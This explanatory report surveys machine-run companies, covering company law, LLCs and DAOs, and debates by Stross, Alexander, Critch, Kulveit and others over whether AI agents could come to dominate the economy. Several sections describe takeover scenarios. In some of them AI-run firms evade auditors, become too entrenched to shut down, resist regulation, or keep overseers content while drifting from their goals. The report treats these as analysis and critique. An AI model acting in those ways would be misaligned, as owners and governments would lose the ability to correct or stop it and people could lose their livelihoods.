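# Machine-run companies: could AI agents come to dominate the economy?

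## What a machine-run company is, and what dominance would mean

A machine-run company is one where AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions over many steps with little supervision, make the everyday decisions. People may still own the company, sit on its board and collect its profits. Because a company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, lawyers, economists and writers on AI have begun to ask whether AI agents, acting through companies, could take over most economic activity from people.

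Two phrases in that question are ambiguous. "Acting through companies" could mean anything from a family firm's route-planning program to a business that no human owns. "Take over" might refer to the work, the wealth, or what the economy produces and for whom.

### What a company is in law

In law, a person is anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, which includes both humans and companies. *Autonomous Organizations*, by the law professor Shawn Bayern, uses the term in this narrow sense. It counts the power to employ someone or to work for someone among a legal person's basic capacities, but leaves out constitutional rights such as free speech. Legal personhood in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or moral worth.

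A small delivery firm might have six vans, a rented depot and contracts with forty local shops. Two sisters funded it and each own half. The vans belong to the firm, not to the sisters, so if one sister runs up private debts, her bank cannot seize a van. Nor can she take one home as her share. The firm's own creditors, such as the garage and the landlord, have first claim on what it owns, which is why they are willing to deal with it. If she sells her half, the contracts continue because the firm signed them, and it is still the same firm. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, call this separation of assets the core of the firm. They argue that the owners could not reproduce it by private contract alone, because they would need the agreement of every creditor each of them might ever have.

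Limited liability, in turn, protects a company's owners from its creditors. If the company cannot pay its debts, the owners lose no more than they put in. This rule is now close to universal, but Armour and colleagues note that English company law lacked it as a standard feature until the mid-nineteenth century, and that shareholders in California were personally liable until 1931. They also think the case for it is much weaker when the creditor is someone the company has injured. The garage can charge more if the firm looks likely to default, but a cyclist hit by one of the vans had no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

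A company cannot sign anything itself, so somebody has to act for it. In an ordinary US corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors to do this. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. The law requires every director to be a natural person (a human being), and it normally allows holders of a majority of the shares to remove a director without giving a reason.

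The limited liability company, or LLC, is a looser form. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, its owners, called members, run it themselves unless their private operating agreement puts a manager in charge. Members are protected from the company's debts just as shareholders are. They can decide most other matters themselves, because the Code's policy is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract in such agreements. This flexibility is why LLCs come up so often in arguments about software.

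### Why software needs a company

No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). Four US states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have ruled it out by statute, but AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that those statutes leave open whether something that is not a legal person may run a corporation.

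The word "agent" means different things in computer science and law. In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts towards a goal. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). An AI agent is an agent only in the first sense. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (DeMott, 2006) sets out the orthodox position that a program can be neither principal nor agent, because it cannot hold rights or owe duties, and so is a tool of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. On this view, although an employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was pursuing his own ends, the user of a malfunctioning program has no equivalent excuse, even if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction.

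Software cannot own a van, but it can make a binding decision that the firm will buy one. Under Ohio's electronic transactions statute, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, two programs can form a contract between their users even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a 2024 text from the United Nations' trade-law commission, also covers systems that form and perform contracts without human review. Bayern (2021), in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, gives the example of a colleague whose pay rise came out of a bulk computer process. Quite possibly no one knew the figure, but the university still owed him the money.

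The company is equally bound when the software makes a mistake. Blycha and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that AI doesn't need a new kind of personhood to take part in commerce, because programs already trade and negotiate on behalf of people. A program can't hold property in its own name, but a company can hold it instead. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who hires no staff and uses AI agents to research the market, build a prototype and prepare a pitch to investors. The agents soon need to buy data, license a patent and close a funding round, and perhaps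 to sue a supplier who fails to deliver. They have to do all of this through the start-up, because they can't do it in their own right.

### Four steps from adviser to ownerless firm

How close the delivery firm is to running without people depends on who makes its decisions, who can overrule them, and who gets the money. Any one of these can change without the others.

At the first step, AI advises a human manager. The software proposes routes, prices and a rota, and the manager accepts or rejects them. In law, the software is only a tool. In practice, the line between advising and deciding is blurry, because a manager who approves four hundred suggestions a day without reading them decides very little. But a human is still supposed to review the suggestions, so the firm is not yet machine-run in the sense used here.

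At the second step, AI manages the company under human directors. The sisters dismiss the manager and sit on the board themselves. AI agents now quote prices to shops, accept orders, book repairs, pay invoices and handle complaints, and the sisters read a summary once a month. Delaware requires directors to be human, but it allows a board to direct the business without running it. The company is machine-run, but people still control it, because the sisters can change the agents' instructions, replace the agents with a rival's product or switch them off, even if they rarely use these powers.

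In the third step, AI manages the company and the human owners can no longer direct it. Bayern offers several reasons owners might agree to this, most of which involve making a promise believable. A publisher might want an independent program to license its authors' works, so that the authors know the publisher will not influence the result. Similarly, shops may be more willing to sign up with the sisters' firm if a published formula sets prices and delivery slots and the owners have given up the right to favour a friend. So the sisters convert the firm to an LLC and sign away their control over it, but still receive the profits every quarter.

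Armour and colleagues split ownership into two parts, the right to control a firm and the right to its net earnings. At this step the sisters hold only the right to the earnings. They have less control than an ordinary small shareholder, who doesn't run the company either but can vote with others to replace the board.

The law might not hold the sisters to their bargain. The Delaware Code lets an LLC's members hand over all their management powers, irrevocably if the document says so, but only to other "persons". Its definition of that word lists humans, trusts, partnerships and governments, among others, but not software. The sisters would also have to give up the right to amend the operating agreement, because otherwise they would still be in control.

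At the fourth step, no human owns or directs the firm. The sisters die or withdraw and nobody takes their place. The agents go on serving the forty shops, and the profit stays in the firm's bank account until the agents spend it on a seventh van or more computing power. Firms without owners already exist. Armour and colleagues define a nonprofit as a firm in which no one may hold both the right to control it and the right to its surplus, and some successful industrial companies take this form. These firms have people on their boards, whereas the delivery firm would have no human managers either. The Delaware Code defines an LLC as having at least one member, but Bayern argues that existing law allows a memberless company.

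This report uses "autonomous company" to mean a machine-run company that no person has the power to direct. Some legal writers call this an "algorithmic entity". The delivery firm qualifies at both the third and fourth steps, because the definition depends on who controls the firm, not who gets the profit. In practice, legal power and actual power can differ. A program runs on somebody's hardware, and people can usually alter it or shut it down regardless of the operating agreement. If the supplier of the delivery firm's AI agents can change their behaviour with an update, the supplier has a good deal of control over the firm, even though it isn't named in the firm's papers.

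A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, runs on rules written into software on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep jointly). In most DAOs, the holders of digital tokens vote on what to do. Those voters are generally people, so a DAO can be automated and still have humans in charge, and despite its name it usually does not reach the fourth step. The legal status of DAOs has been uncertain. Bayern writes that organizations like the best-known example, a venture fund called "the DAO", are probably either nothing at all in law, or unincorporated nonprofit associations, or general partnerships. The difference matters to participants because partners in a general partnership do not have limited liability.

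Some legislatures have since created a legal form for DAOs. Wyoming has let them register as LLCs since 2021 and added a nonprofit version in 2024, and the Marshall Islands passed its own act in 2022. Blycha and colleagues stress that in each case the legal person is the organization, not any software inside it, and that people still have to register it.

### Three senses of dominance

If most firms came to resemble the delivery firm, whether machines dominated the economy would depend on which step the firms had reached and who their customers were.

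Dominance in operation means that machines make most economic decisions and do most of the work. The second step is enough for this. Once the firm has self-driving vans and robots to load them, it employs no people. If it takes in $1 million a year and spends $850,000 on vehicles, electricity, rent and computing, the remaining $150,000 goes to the sisters, who spend it on houses and holidays. The parcels still go to the households that ordered them. In an entire economy like this, machines would do nearly everything, and people would own the firms and consume the output.

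Dominance in ownership means that machines or autonomous companies hold most of the wealth and receive most of the income. This could happen if many firms reached the fourth step, where each $150,000 stays with the company that earned it and no human has a claim on it. The third step is harder to classify because the sisters still receive the profits, but an autonomous company holds the vans and the cash. If that company may decide for itself how much to pay out, the sisters' claim could be worth little.

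Human ownership can coexist with great hardship, because whether people hold wealth is a separate question from how it is divided among them. If machines do all the work, the drivers and the manager have lost their wages, and the sisters' wealth does not help them.

Dominance in demand means that most output is made for machines rather than people. Judging this requires tracing goods to their final use. If an ownerless firm buys a van to deliver groceries to households, the van still serves people indirectly. But if the firm uses the van to carry processors between data centres whose output goes into building more data centres, there may be no human customer anywhere along the chain.

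This can happen even under human ownership. The sisters might own every share of a firm that serves only other machine-run companies, and reinvest every dollar, so that neither its output nor its profit ever reaches a person. An ownerless firm might deliver only groceries to households. Over a long period, though, demand probably follows ownership, because whoever receives the income decides what to buy. If households receive a shrinking share of income, they can buy only a shrinking share of what the economy makes.

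The main views on machine-run companies differ over how far along this path things will go, or should. One view is that competition will push people out altogether, because firms that keep slow or expensive humans in charge will lose business to firms that do not. Those who expect people to remain as owners and customers can accept even complete dominance in operation but deny that the other two kinds follow from it. Another group argues that machines should be allowed to own property and companies, partly so that there is something to sue when they do harm, while their opponents want the law to forbid it. Some of these disagreements involve questions that can be checked, such as whether company law already permits a company that no person controls. Economists can work out the conditions under which machines would outcompete people, and there are some records of AI agents running actual businesses,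 as well as a much longer history of automated trading. The dispute over whether machines should have such rights is partly about values, but it also depends on predictions, especially about what competition would do to people who try to keep control.

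## The view that competition pushes people out of the economy

Suppose the two sisters insist on approving every quote their delivery firm gives, while a rival lets AI agents quote prices in a second, day or night. Some of the forty shops switch to the rival. The sisters can stop checking the quotes, or keep checking and lose more shops. Either way, people end up directing a smaller share of the town's deliveries, even though nobody wanted that.

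People who expect competition to push humans out of the economy think this choice will come up in firm after firm, and then for owners, banks and governments. Their argument does not assume an AI system that plots against anyone. It comes from a novel, a talk, two blog posts and a long research paper. Much of this material is fiction or openly speculative, so the strength of the argument depends on whether each step would also follow in the real world.

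### How Manfred Macx sets companies free

Charles Stross's science-fiction novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through a century in which machines overtake human intelligence. In the second chapter, a lawyer phones the inventor Manfred Macx, whose wife is divorcing him, and asks whether he is a director of a company with a long numerical name. He is only a technical contractor. The company's president, secretary and chair are three other companies, which also own all its shares, and its internal rules are a computer program.

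Macx's software founds such companies and handles their paperwork, from filing accounts to voting in directors. Every company has three others as directors and is a director of three more. Each runs a script that carries out its directors' orders and passes orders on to the companies below it. Some hold patents that Macx has transferred to them, while others only sit on boards. He has more than 16,000 companies when the lawsuits start and 1,048,575 a few days later, which takes only about six doublings. Another thousand companies cost him almost nothing because he doesn't have to find directors and staff for them, as an ordinary founder would.

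His wife's lawyers respond with software that files a lawsuit every sixteen seconds. Some of the suits accuse companies with no employees of age discrimination. Macx works out that a week of this would swamp every court in the United States. Courts and company registries can normally keep up because founding or suing a company takes time and money. When software does the work, officials receive more filings than they can read.

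Macx escapes by selling control of the company at the top of the tree. He moves valuable music rights into the network, where they pass from company to company about every fifty milliseconds, and signs his share of the profits over to his wife. He explains that she is now the main shareholder, "except she doesn't control anything". Like the sisters at the third step, she has a right to the earnings but no power to direct the business. Macx hopes such a network will one day protect AI systems from legal attack.

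The machine-run companies are not yet autonomous, because whoever controls the company at the top can instruct all the rest. That control is why an investor will pay for the top company, and the new owner has a human manager. The chapter makes a good case that layers of ownership can hide human control cheaply, but nobody in it loses that control by accident. The scheme would also fail with Delaware corporations, because their directors must be human.

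Macx offers the network to a former Italian minister, Gianni Vittoria, as a system for planning the economy. Vittoria is glad that the companies need no people, but he insists that they must not direct people, because that would enslave people to an abstract machine. Macx answers that the market is already an abstract machine. If he is right, competition limited what owners and managers could do long before AI, and the question is what changes once the competitors no longer need people.

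### Economics 2.0 and the people outside it

In the novel's later chapters, people routinely give AI systems companies so that the AIs count as legal persons. Macx's daughter Amber compares the result to a new biosphere. She warns that the companies' algorithms reallocate scarce resources and will reallocate anyone who does not get out of the way.

In Stross's story, capitalism collapses by about the 2070s because a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 does its job better. With ordinary money, a seller learns what a buyer wants only from what the buyer is willing to pay. Economics 2.0 apparently uses detailed models of what each party wants and values. Stross does not explain it in enough detail to check whether it would be more efficient, so its superiority is an assumption of the plot.

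Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, picks out the passages in the novel that explain why people cannot take part in Economics 2.0. Some try to keep up by moving their minds into computers and running several copies at once, but the copies are still human and too limited. Further extensions would let them take full part, but would replace their continuous consciousness with a log of bids and requests between programs. Macx's grandson remarks that you can't retrain as a seagull, and that retooling for Economics 2.0 is about as hard. A weaver who loses her job to a loom can look for work that looms can't do, but people in the novel have no such work left because having a human mind is itself the obstacle.

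The refugees who settle on Saturn still live well. According to the leaflet for new arrivals, food, housing, clothes and air are free. The society is richer than any they remember, but a poor backwater compared with its neighbours. Newcomers probably have no skills that anyone would pay for, and they would need "dehumanizing cognitive surgery" to participate fully in the richer economy. The settlement has banned people from founding limited liability companies, and the leaflet advises against signing contracts with anything that runs Economics 2.0.

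So these people are in danger because the machines compete with them for matter and sunlight, not because the leading economy excludes them. The machines are taking the inner planets apart to build computers, and the half-finished shell of processors around the sun already blocks so much light that plants on Earth are dying. The ban on companies can't prevent this, since it binds only those who live under it. People in the novel could get by outside the market if they had a secure claim on physical resources, but they don't.

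### Corporations as slow AI

Stross later made a related argument about the present in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave to a congress of hackers in Leipzig in December 2017. He rejects the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence on which his own novel depends, as a religion in disguise. He then claims that artificial intelligence has existed for centuries in the form of the corporation. He sees 1844 as the decisive date, when a British act let anyone register a company for a fee. Before then, founders needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

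Corporations have different official aims, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. Stross argues that they all share a hidden aim, to bring in revenue, because a corporation that fails at this goes bust or gets taken over by a bigger one. He likens them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal. A corporation keeps each employee only until software or another person can do the job more efficiently. Even chief executives lose their jobs once they damage the business.

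Corporations can also raise revenue by changing the conditions they work under. Stross's example is the car industry, which needs roads, fuel stations and suitable laws, and pays lobbyists to get them. Firms therefore compete partly by influencing the governments that regulate them. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) reports that the writer Ted Chiang takes a similar view of corporations.

The comparison strengthens the case in one respect, because the case no longer depends on a machine having a will of its own. If firms that put revenue first outlast the others, the survivors will look as if they have a single goal, whatever the people inside them want. Stross says that a typical corporation in the S&P 500 share index lasted about sixty years in the 1950s and now lasts less than twenty. That figure suggests that the pressure on firms is real, but it doesn't show whether the pressure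 harms people. Until recently, every corporation also depended on staff who could refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist, so the analogy doesn't show how corporations would behave without them.

### The battery maker in "Ascended Economy?"

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had worked through that case a year earlier, in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants the profit for some other reason. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who buys a car to drive her child to football practice.

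Alexander then removes the people one group at a time. An algorithm that improves battery designs replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a business-running program replaces the chief executive. Each replacement makes sense for profit, and a board of ordinary people might approve it. The company has then reached dominance in operation, though people still own the shares and buy the cars.

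Next, an investment fund controlled by an algorithm buys the company. Alexander thinks such funds could beat Wall Street partly because human fund managers take a large cut. If no human owns the fund, this is dominance in ownership. Finally, the car buyers disappear, and the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Once this has happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that supply other algorithm-run companies. Under this dominance in demand, the economy builds mines, roads and factories and grows quickly by every usual measure, but none of its output reaches people.

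The early steps have an obvious motive, but it is not clear why firms would take the last one and stop making things for people who can pay. Alexander offers two mechanisms. One is a closed loop, in which a company that turns steel into mining robots trades with a company that uses mining robots to produce steel, and the pair expands indefinitely without any other customer. He admits that the real economy is vastly more complicated and that he can't say whether such a loop could form, though he adds that one would be enough. The two firms in his example would also need electricity, land and spare parts, and to pay for these they would have to sell something to outsiders. A loop could do without human customers only if it contained nearly every industry it bought from.

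The other mechanism is gradual drift. There might be a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, each serving the layer below it slightly imperfectly. If every layer kept 99% of what the one below it wanted, about 37% would be left after a hundred layers. This illustration assumes that the errors all add up. In practice some might cancel out, and a customer at any layer can refuse goods it has no use for. Alexander's own example is a plan to put floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders can exploit tiny delays in price signals, and he is not sure which human need that serves.

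Alexander is more confident that automated companies would be hard to regulate. Companies already look for, and often find, loopholes in rules that cost them money. Automated companies would do so with more intelligence and no scruples except those programmed into them. Some would also be hard to shut down. Alexander imagines a ride-hailing program with no office or staff that takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but they could not close the service without arresting all the drivers and passengers. He concludes that controlling companies would change from a political problem into the technical problem of giving AI systems the right goals, which he considers much harder.

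Alexander did not expect this to happen, mainly because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the closed loop more plausible in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He tells nearly the same story several times, changing who does what.

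In the version that starts with management, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash, workflow and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job, including settling quarrels among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with each other. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from outside, and Critch calls them the production web. This resolves much of the difficulty with Alexander's steel and robots, because the web has its own land and power.

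One of these companies then develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years the web has replaced its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Human board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. People who want to sue struggle to show harm, because goods are plentiful and cheap, and competition law looks mainly at whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' sites are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, for anyone to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and people die out.

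The second version has the same ending as the first but starts with engineers. Coding software replaces them at every level up to chief technology officer. Firms then use it to build automated negotiators, and the management software comes last.

In the third version, human institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves, so the companies keep using them and the records survive. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how this benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose importance. By the time citizens call for the companies to be shut down, their governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

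Critch draws from this the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and that person catches up. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going. If a firm slows down, its orders and production move to firms that do not.

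This is why he thinks it makes little difference which job or firm is automated first. If software takes over management, human engineers become the slowest part of the business, and whoever automates engineering next gains an advantage. The same is true of management if engineering is automated first. A company that keeps its human staff on principle does not stop the process, because a competitor takes its customers.

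For the same reason, Critch thinks it may not be enough to align AI systems one at a time, so that each does what its users intend. He still wants AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalize people, but he also proposes reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He concedes that someone would first have to work out what "tolerable" means in each industry. He also supports a proposal to have private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI, because such a process might keep pace with the technology. He argues that persuading a whole group to change course can be easier than persuading one member, since nobody then loses by going first.

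The three versions support the claim about order better than the claim about alignment. Critch varies which jobs are automated first and how banks respond, but in every version the companies' real objectives are large, opaque sets of parameters that training has tuned for productivity. So he does not show what would happen if every company did what its owners wanted. Competition might still push those owners to put growth before everything else, but they would know what their companies were doing and could agree to stop. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this part of the argument in a reply to Critch.

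### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most general version of the argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because these systems have always needed people to function. Citizens and customers can steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the need for human work also protects people without anyone intending it. The importance of that need is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

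Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed close to 60% for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because they can do useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones. On this view, if AI can do the complex tasks too, households no longer get money from firms as wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want.

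Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures towards this outcome. The most familiar is that firms which keep close human oversight lose to firms which hand decisions to AI. AI labour is also easier to expand, because a firm can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, whereas every new human expert needs years of training. Governments add to AI's advantage by taxing and regulating human employment much more heavily than software. Finally, the expectation of automation can bring it forward. If people believe that software will soon do accounting, students have less reason to study accounting and firms have less reason to train them, so both invest elsewhere before the software works well.

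The process could look like success for a long time. In a simplified projection based on scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. Workers who judged the danger by their pay would see no reason to worry until very late.

They distinguish two possible endings. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income from the state, but control a shrinking part of a growing economy. Nearly all activity may eventually go into computing for purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, though entertainment might still be almost free. This happens because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive is no longer profitable. The refugees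 on Saturn live in something like relative disempowerment and are fleeing absolute disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep supporting the obvious remedy of taxing the machines and sharing out the proceeds. They argue that public education and wider voting rights came about partly because states needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from automation could also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Past regimes that treated people terribly still relied on human labour and eventually failed if they could not feed their workers. That limit would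 disappear if states no longer depended on human labour.

This is the most complete version of the view, because it explains why the usual defences might fail together. Its weak point is the claim that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need them. If pay is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, households must already fund spending worth at least 10% of GDP from sources other than wages, such as dividends, pensions, benefits or borrowing. Shops serve retired people even though they do little paid work. Retired people's income depends on property rights and on voters' willingness to keep paying pensions, so the argument holds only if those fail too. Kulveit and colleagues think they might, but we can't tell from history, because retired people have always lived among workers who expected to retire.

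A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), reduces a gradual-disempowerment scenario to a chain of causes for risk managers: AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford to survive. Most of the protection then has to come late in the chain, through control over how society adopts AI and support for people's basic needs. If the danger comes only from lost income, a reliable basic income would break the chain. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a population without bargaining power can't make sure the basic income stays reliable.

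*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, noting that gradual scenarios like these assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. But if progress stalled for twenty years with a third of all tasks still done by people, firms would continue to need workers, and governments would have time to write new rules while those workers could still strike.

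### The premises the stories share

The plots differ, but people lose control of the economy in them only if three things happen.

1. Machine-run firms win on cost or speed in nearly every line of business, and in management and investment as well as routine work. An advantage in most tasks would not be enough, because a firm that needed people for the rest would still have to pay them and keep them willing to work. It would count against this premise if AI agents turned out to run real businesses badly, or if their electricity and hardware cost more than the people they replaced.

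2. Owners stop steering. Macx signs his control away, an automated fund buys Alexander's battery maker, and Critch's board members keep their seats but no longer understand the business. Owners might avoid this if a right to step in cost them little, or if they could use AI systems of their own to check on the ones that run the firm. It also matters whether company law lets anyone give up control for good.

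3. Regulators fall behind, because they are too slow, because countries compete for business, or because companies influence the people who make the rules. A government would not need to match the companies' speed if it could cut off something they depend on, such as a bank account, a power supply or the registration that lets them own property.

The bleakest outcomes also require that machine-run firms can survive and grow without selling anything to people. Alexander's loop and Critch's production web both depend on this, but the corporations in Stross's 2017 talk do not, since their revenue still comes from human customers.

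## The view that people stay on as owners and customers

Companies need founders and investors, and so far these have been people who wanted something in return. Replacing the staff with AI agents does not change who is entitled to the profit. On this view, it is likely, or at least possible, that AI agents will come to run most companies, but they would become the main owners and customers only if something else went wrong.

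### Tracing ownership back to people

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander raises this argument against his own story. The first companies must sell to people, because there are no other companies yet. Later companies can sell to earlier ones, but however long the chain grows, every company in it ultimately depends on sales to people. A mill sells steel to a van factory, the factory sells vans to the two sisters' delivery firm, and the firm carries parcels to households. If the households stop ordering, the mill eventually loses business too.

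Alexander tentatively expects ownership to work the same way. A fund may own a company, and that fund may belong to another fund, but people put up the original money, so he thinks they will remain "the stockholders of last resort". He asks in brackets whether this is right.

This view is certainly right about how companies begin. Whether it stays right depends on what happens to the shares. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity, with no person in charge, to fund mathematical research. He doesn't think this would matter much, because if such charities held 0.1% of the money, they would direct about 0.1% of the economy, and the rest would still serve people.

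But shares of wealth change. A charity that spent its income on mathematics would stay small, but one that reinvested everything would grow. Suppose the second charity starts with 0.1% of all wealth, and people hold the rest but reinvest only a fifth of their returns. If both earn the same return, nobody earns wages and nobody taxes the charity, it will own as much as all of humanity before people's wealth has grown sixfold. So ownership can shift from people to entities that nobody owns, without fraud or force, if those entities reinvest a larger share of their returns than people do.

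Even if people own the automated economy, some may own none of it. Alexander hopes that governments and charities would give each citizen a few shares, which he thinks would be a really good outcome, at least for a time. He also worries that if output grows much faster than population, a few billion people may struggle to find uses for it, and he pictures the very rich ordering water from glaciers on Pluto. Such spending would be wasteful, but the economy would still be serving people.

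### A steel company and a mining-robot company

Alexander allows one exception to the chain, the loop in which a steel company and a mining-robot company trade only with each other. Each would sell its product for money, but would also accept the other's product as payment if the price was low enough.

As an invented example, suppose a robot contains ten tonnes of steel and digs enough ore to make twelve tonnes before it wears out. Ten robots then supply 120 tonnes of steel, enough for twelve new robots. The number of robots grows by a fifth each generation and doubles in about four generations. If each robot dug only enough ore for nine tonnes, ten robots would be replaced by nine, and the number would keep shrinking until none were left.

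Even a healthy surplus isn't enough to keep the loop going, because two ordinary companies in this position would sell the two extra robots to somebody else and pay the money to their shareholders. The loop continues only if the software in charge treats robots and steel as worth having for their own sake. That could happen by mistake. Somebody might train the steel company's agents to raise tonnage, because more tonnage normally means more profit, and the agents might go on raising it after it stopped adding to profit.

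The shareholders would then have to let it continue, and they might, because investors often accept years without a dividend from a fast-growing company if they expect to collect later. A pair of companies that doubled every four generations would look like an excellent investment until an owner tried to take money out. The owners could then order the agents to sell steel for cash, which would end the loop unless the agents could refuse or the owners had signed away the power to give orders.

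Alexander thinks such a loop could form only by accident, because companies exist to meet some demand and there is no demand for loops. A rich person could pay for one but would have little reason to. He gives a small example of such an accident, in which two pricing algorithms drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. The comparison is limited because a price can rise without using anything up, while a runaway steel industry needs more ore and power at every step, and whoever owns the ore or the power station can refuse to sell.

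So the loop requires both that companies have the wrong goal and that their owners can't or don't correct it. Paul Christiano pressed Critch on this point.

### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

Critch's production web is in effect Alexander's loop extended to most of industry. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes each company in the web as loosely "maximizing production" in its own sector. In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why any company would do that if its AI systems served its shareholders.

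A firm that serves its shareholders can also automate everything, join the same network of fast deals and produce just as cheaply. Christiano agreed that competition would push firms to produce and save a great deal, as it already pushes people. But he argued that this doesn't determine what eventually happens to the proceeds. A shop comparing quotes could not tell apart two delivery firms with identical agents, vans and prices, even if one pays the sisters $150,000 a year when they ask for it and the other has nobody who can ask.

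The ownerless firm does grow faster, because it never pays anything out, but Christiano thinks this advantage is tiny. If savers on average reinvest 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, he estimates that this person's share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that wealth's growth rate is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the loss is only about 31%. In an economy 10,000 times larger, people could consume as much as the whole world produces today and use only a ten-thousandth of output. He adds that taxes and wars move far more wealth between savers and spenders than a gap like this does.

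The reasoning holds for people who save 95% of their income but not for those who save 20%, as the example of the charity shows. In the early years, before the economy has grown much, saving 95% would be a hardship for nearly everyone. To keep their share, human owners would have to become very thrifty just as they were losing their wages to machines, or governments would have to tax companies that never spend. The objection shows that a firm need not abandon its owners to survive, but not that owners will keep their share whatever they do.

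One of Critch's answers is that alignment is a matter of degree. A system can be 99.99% aligned and still go badly wrong if the shortfall compounds, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Like Alexander's argument about a hundred layers of companies, this assumes that errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.

His account of why nobody would correct them is more persuasive. An automated chief executive at first serves its board well, and the board meets with it regularly to adjust its aims. But the meetings slow the company down, and competitors that have dropped theirs are winning business, so the board tells the system to act without meetings. The directors tell it to carry on even if it warns that its decisions will drift from what they want. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would lose business, and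 competition law may hinder an agreement to stop together.

Christiano replied that a system like this is misaligned. If it keeps the directors content from day to day while moving further from what they really want, it is doing what alignment research is meant to prevent. He also asked why an automated chief executive that did serve its owners wouldn't warn the board about where things were heading, since the outcome would be a catastrophe for everyone it worked for.

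Critch also argued, drawing partly on the writer Wei Dai, that groups whose members share one simple value, such as more production, may cooperate more easily than groups with many conflicting values. The productive parts of rival countries might then work together so well that they overwhelm the societies that host them. Christiano asked for an example and objected that if American and Chinese factories make the same product, an American firm that gives its know-how to a Chinese one loses money and shrinks, so competition selects against such sharing. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less when both gained by it. That is true, but two firms loyal to their shareholders could make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to firms that no longer serve theirs.

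Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, argued that if their AI advisers were honest and competent, the leaders of the United States and China would learthat unregulated automation was about to kill everyone, including them. A handful of powerful states could then force a slowdown, and Shulman thought they would want to, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century from a race between two or more cultures.

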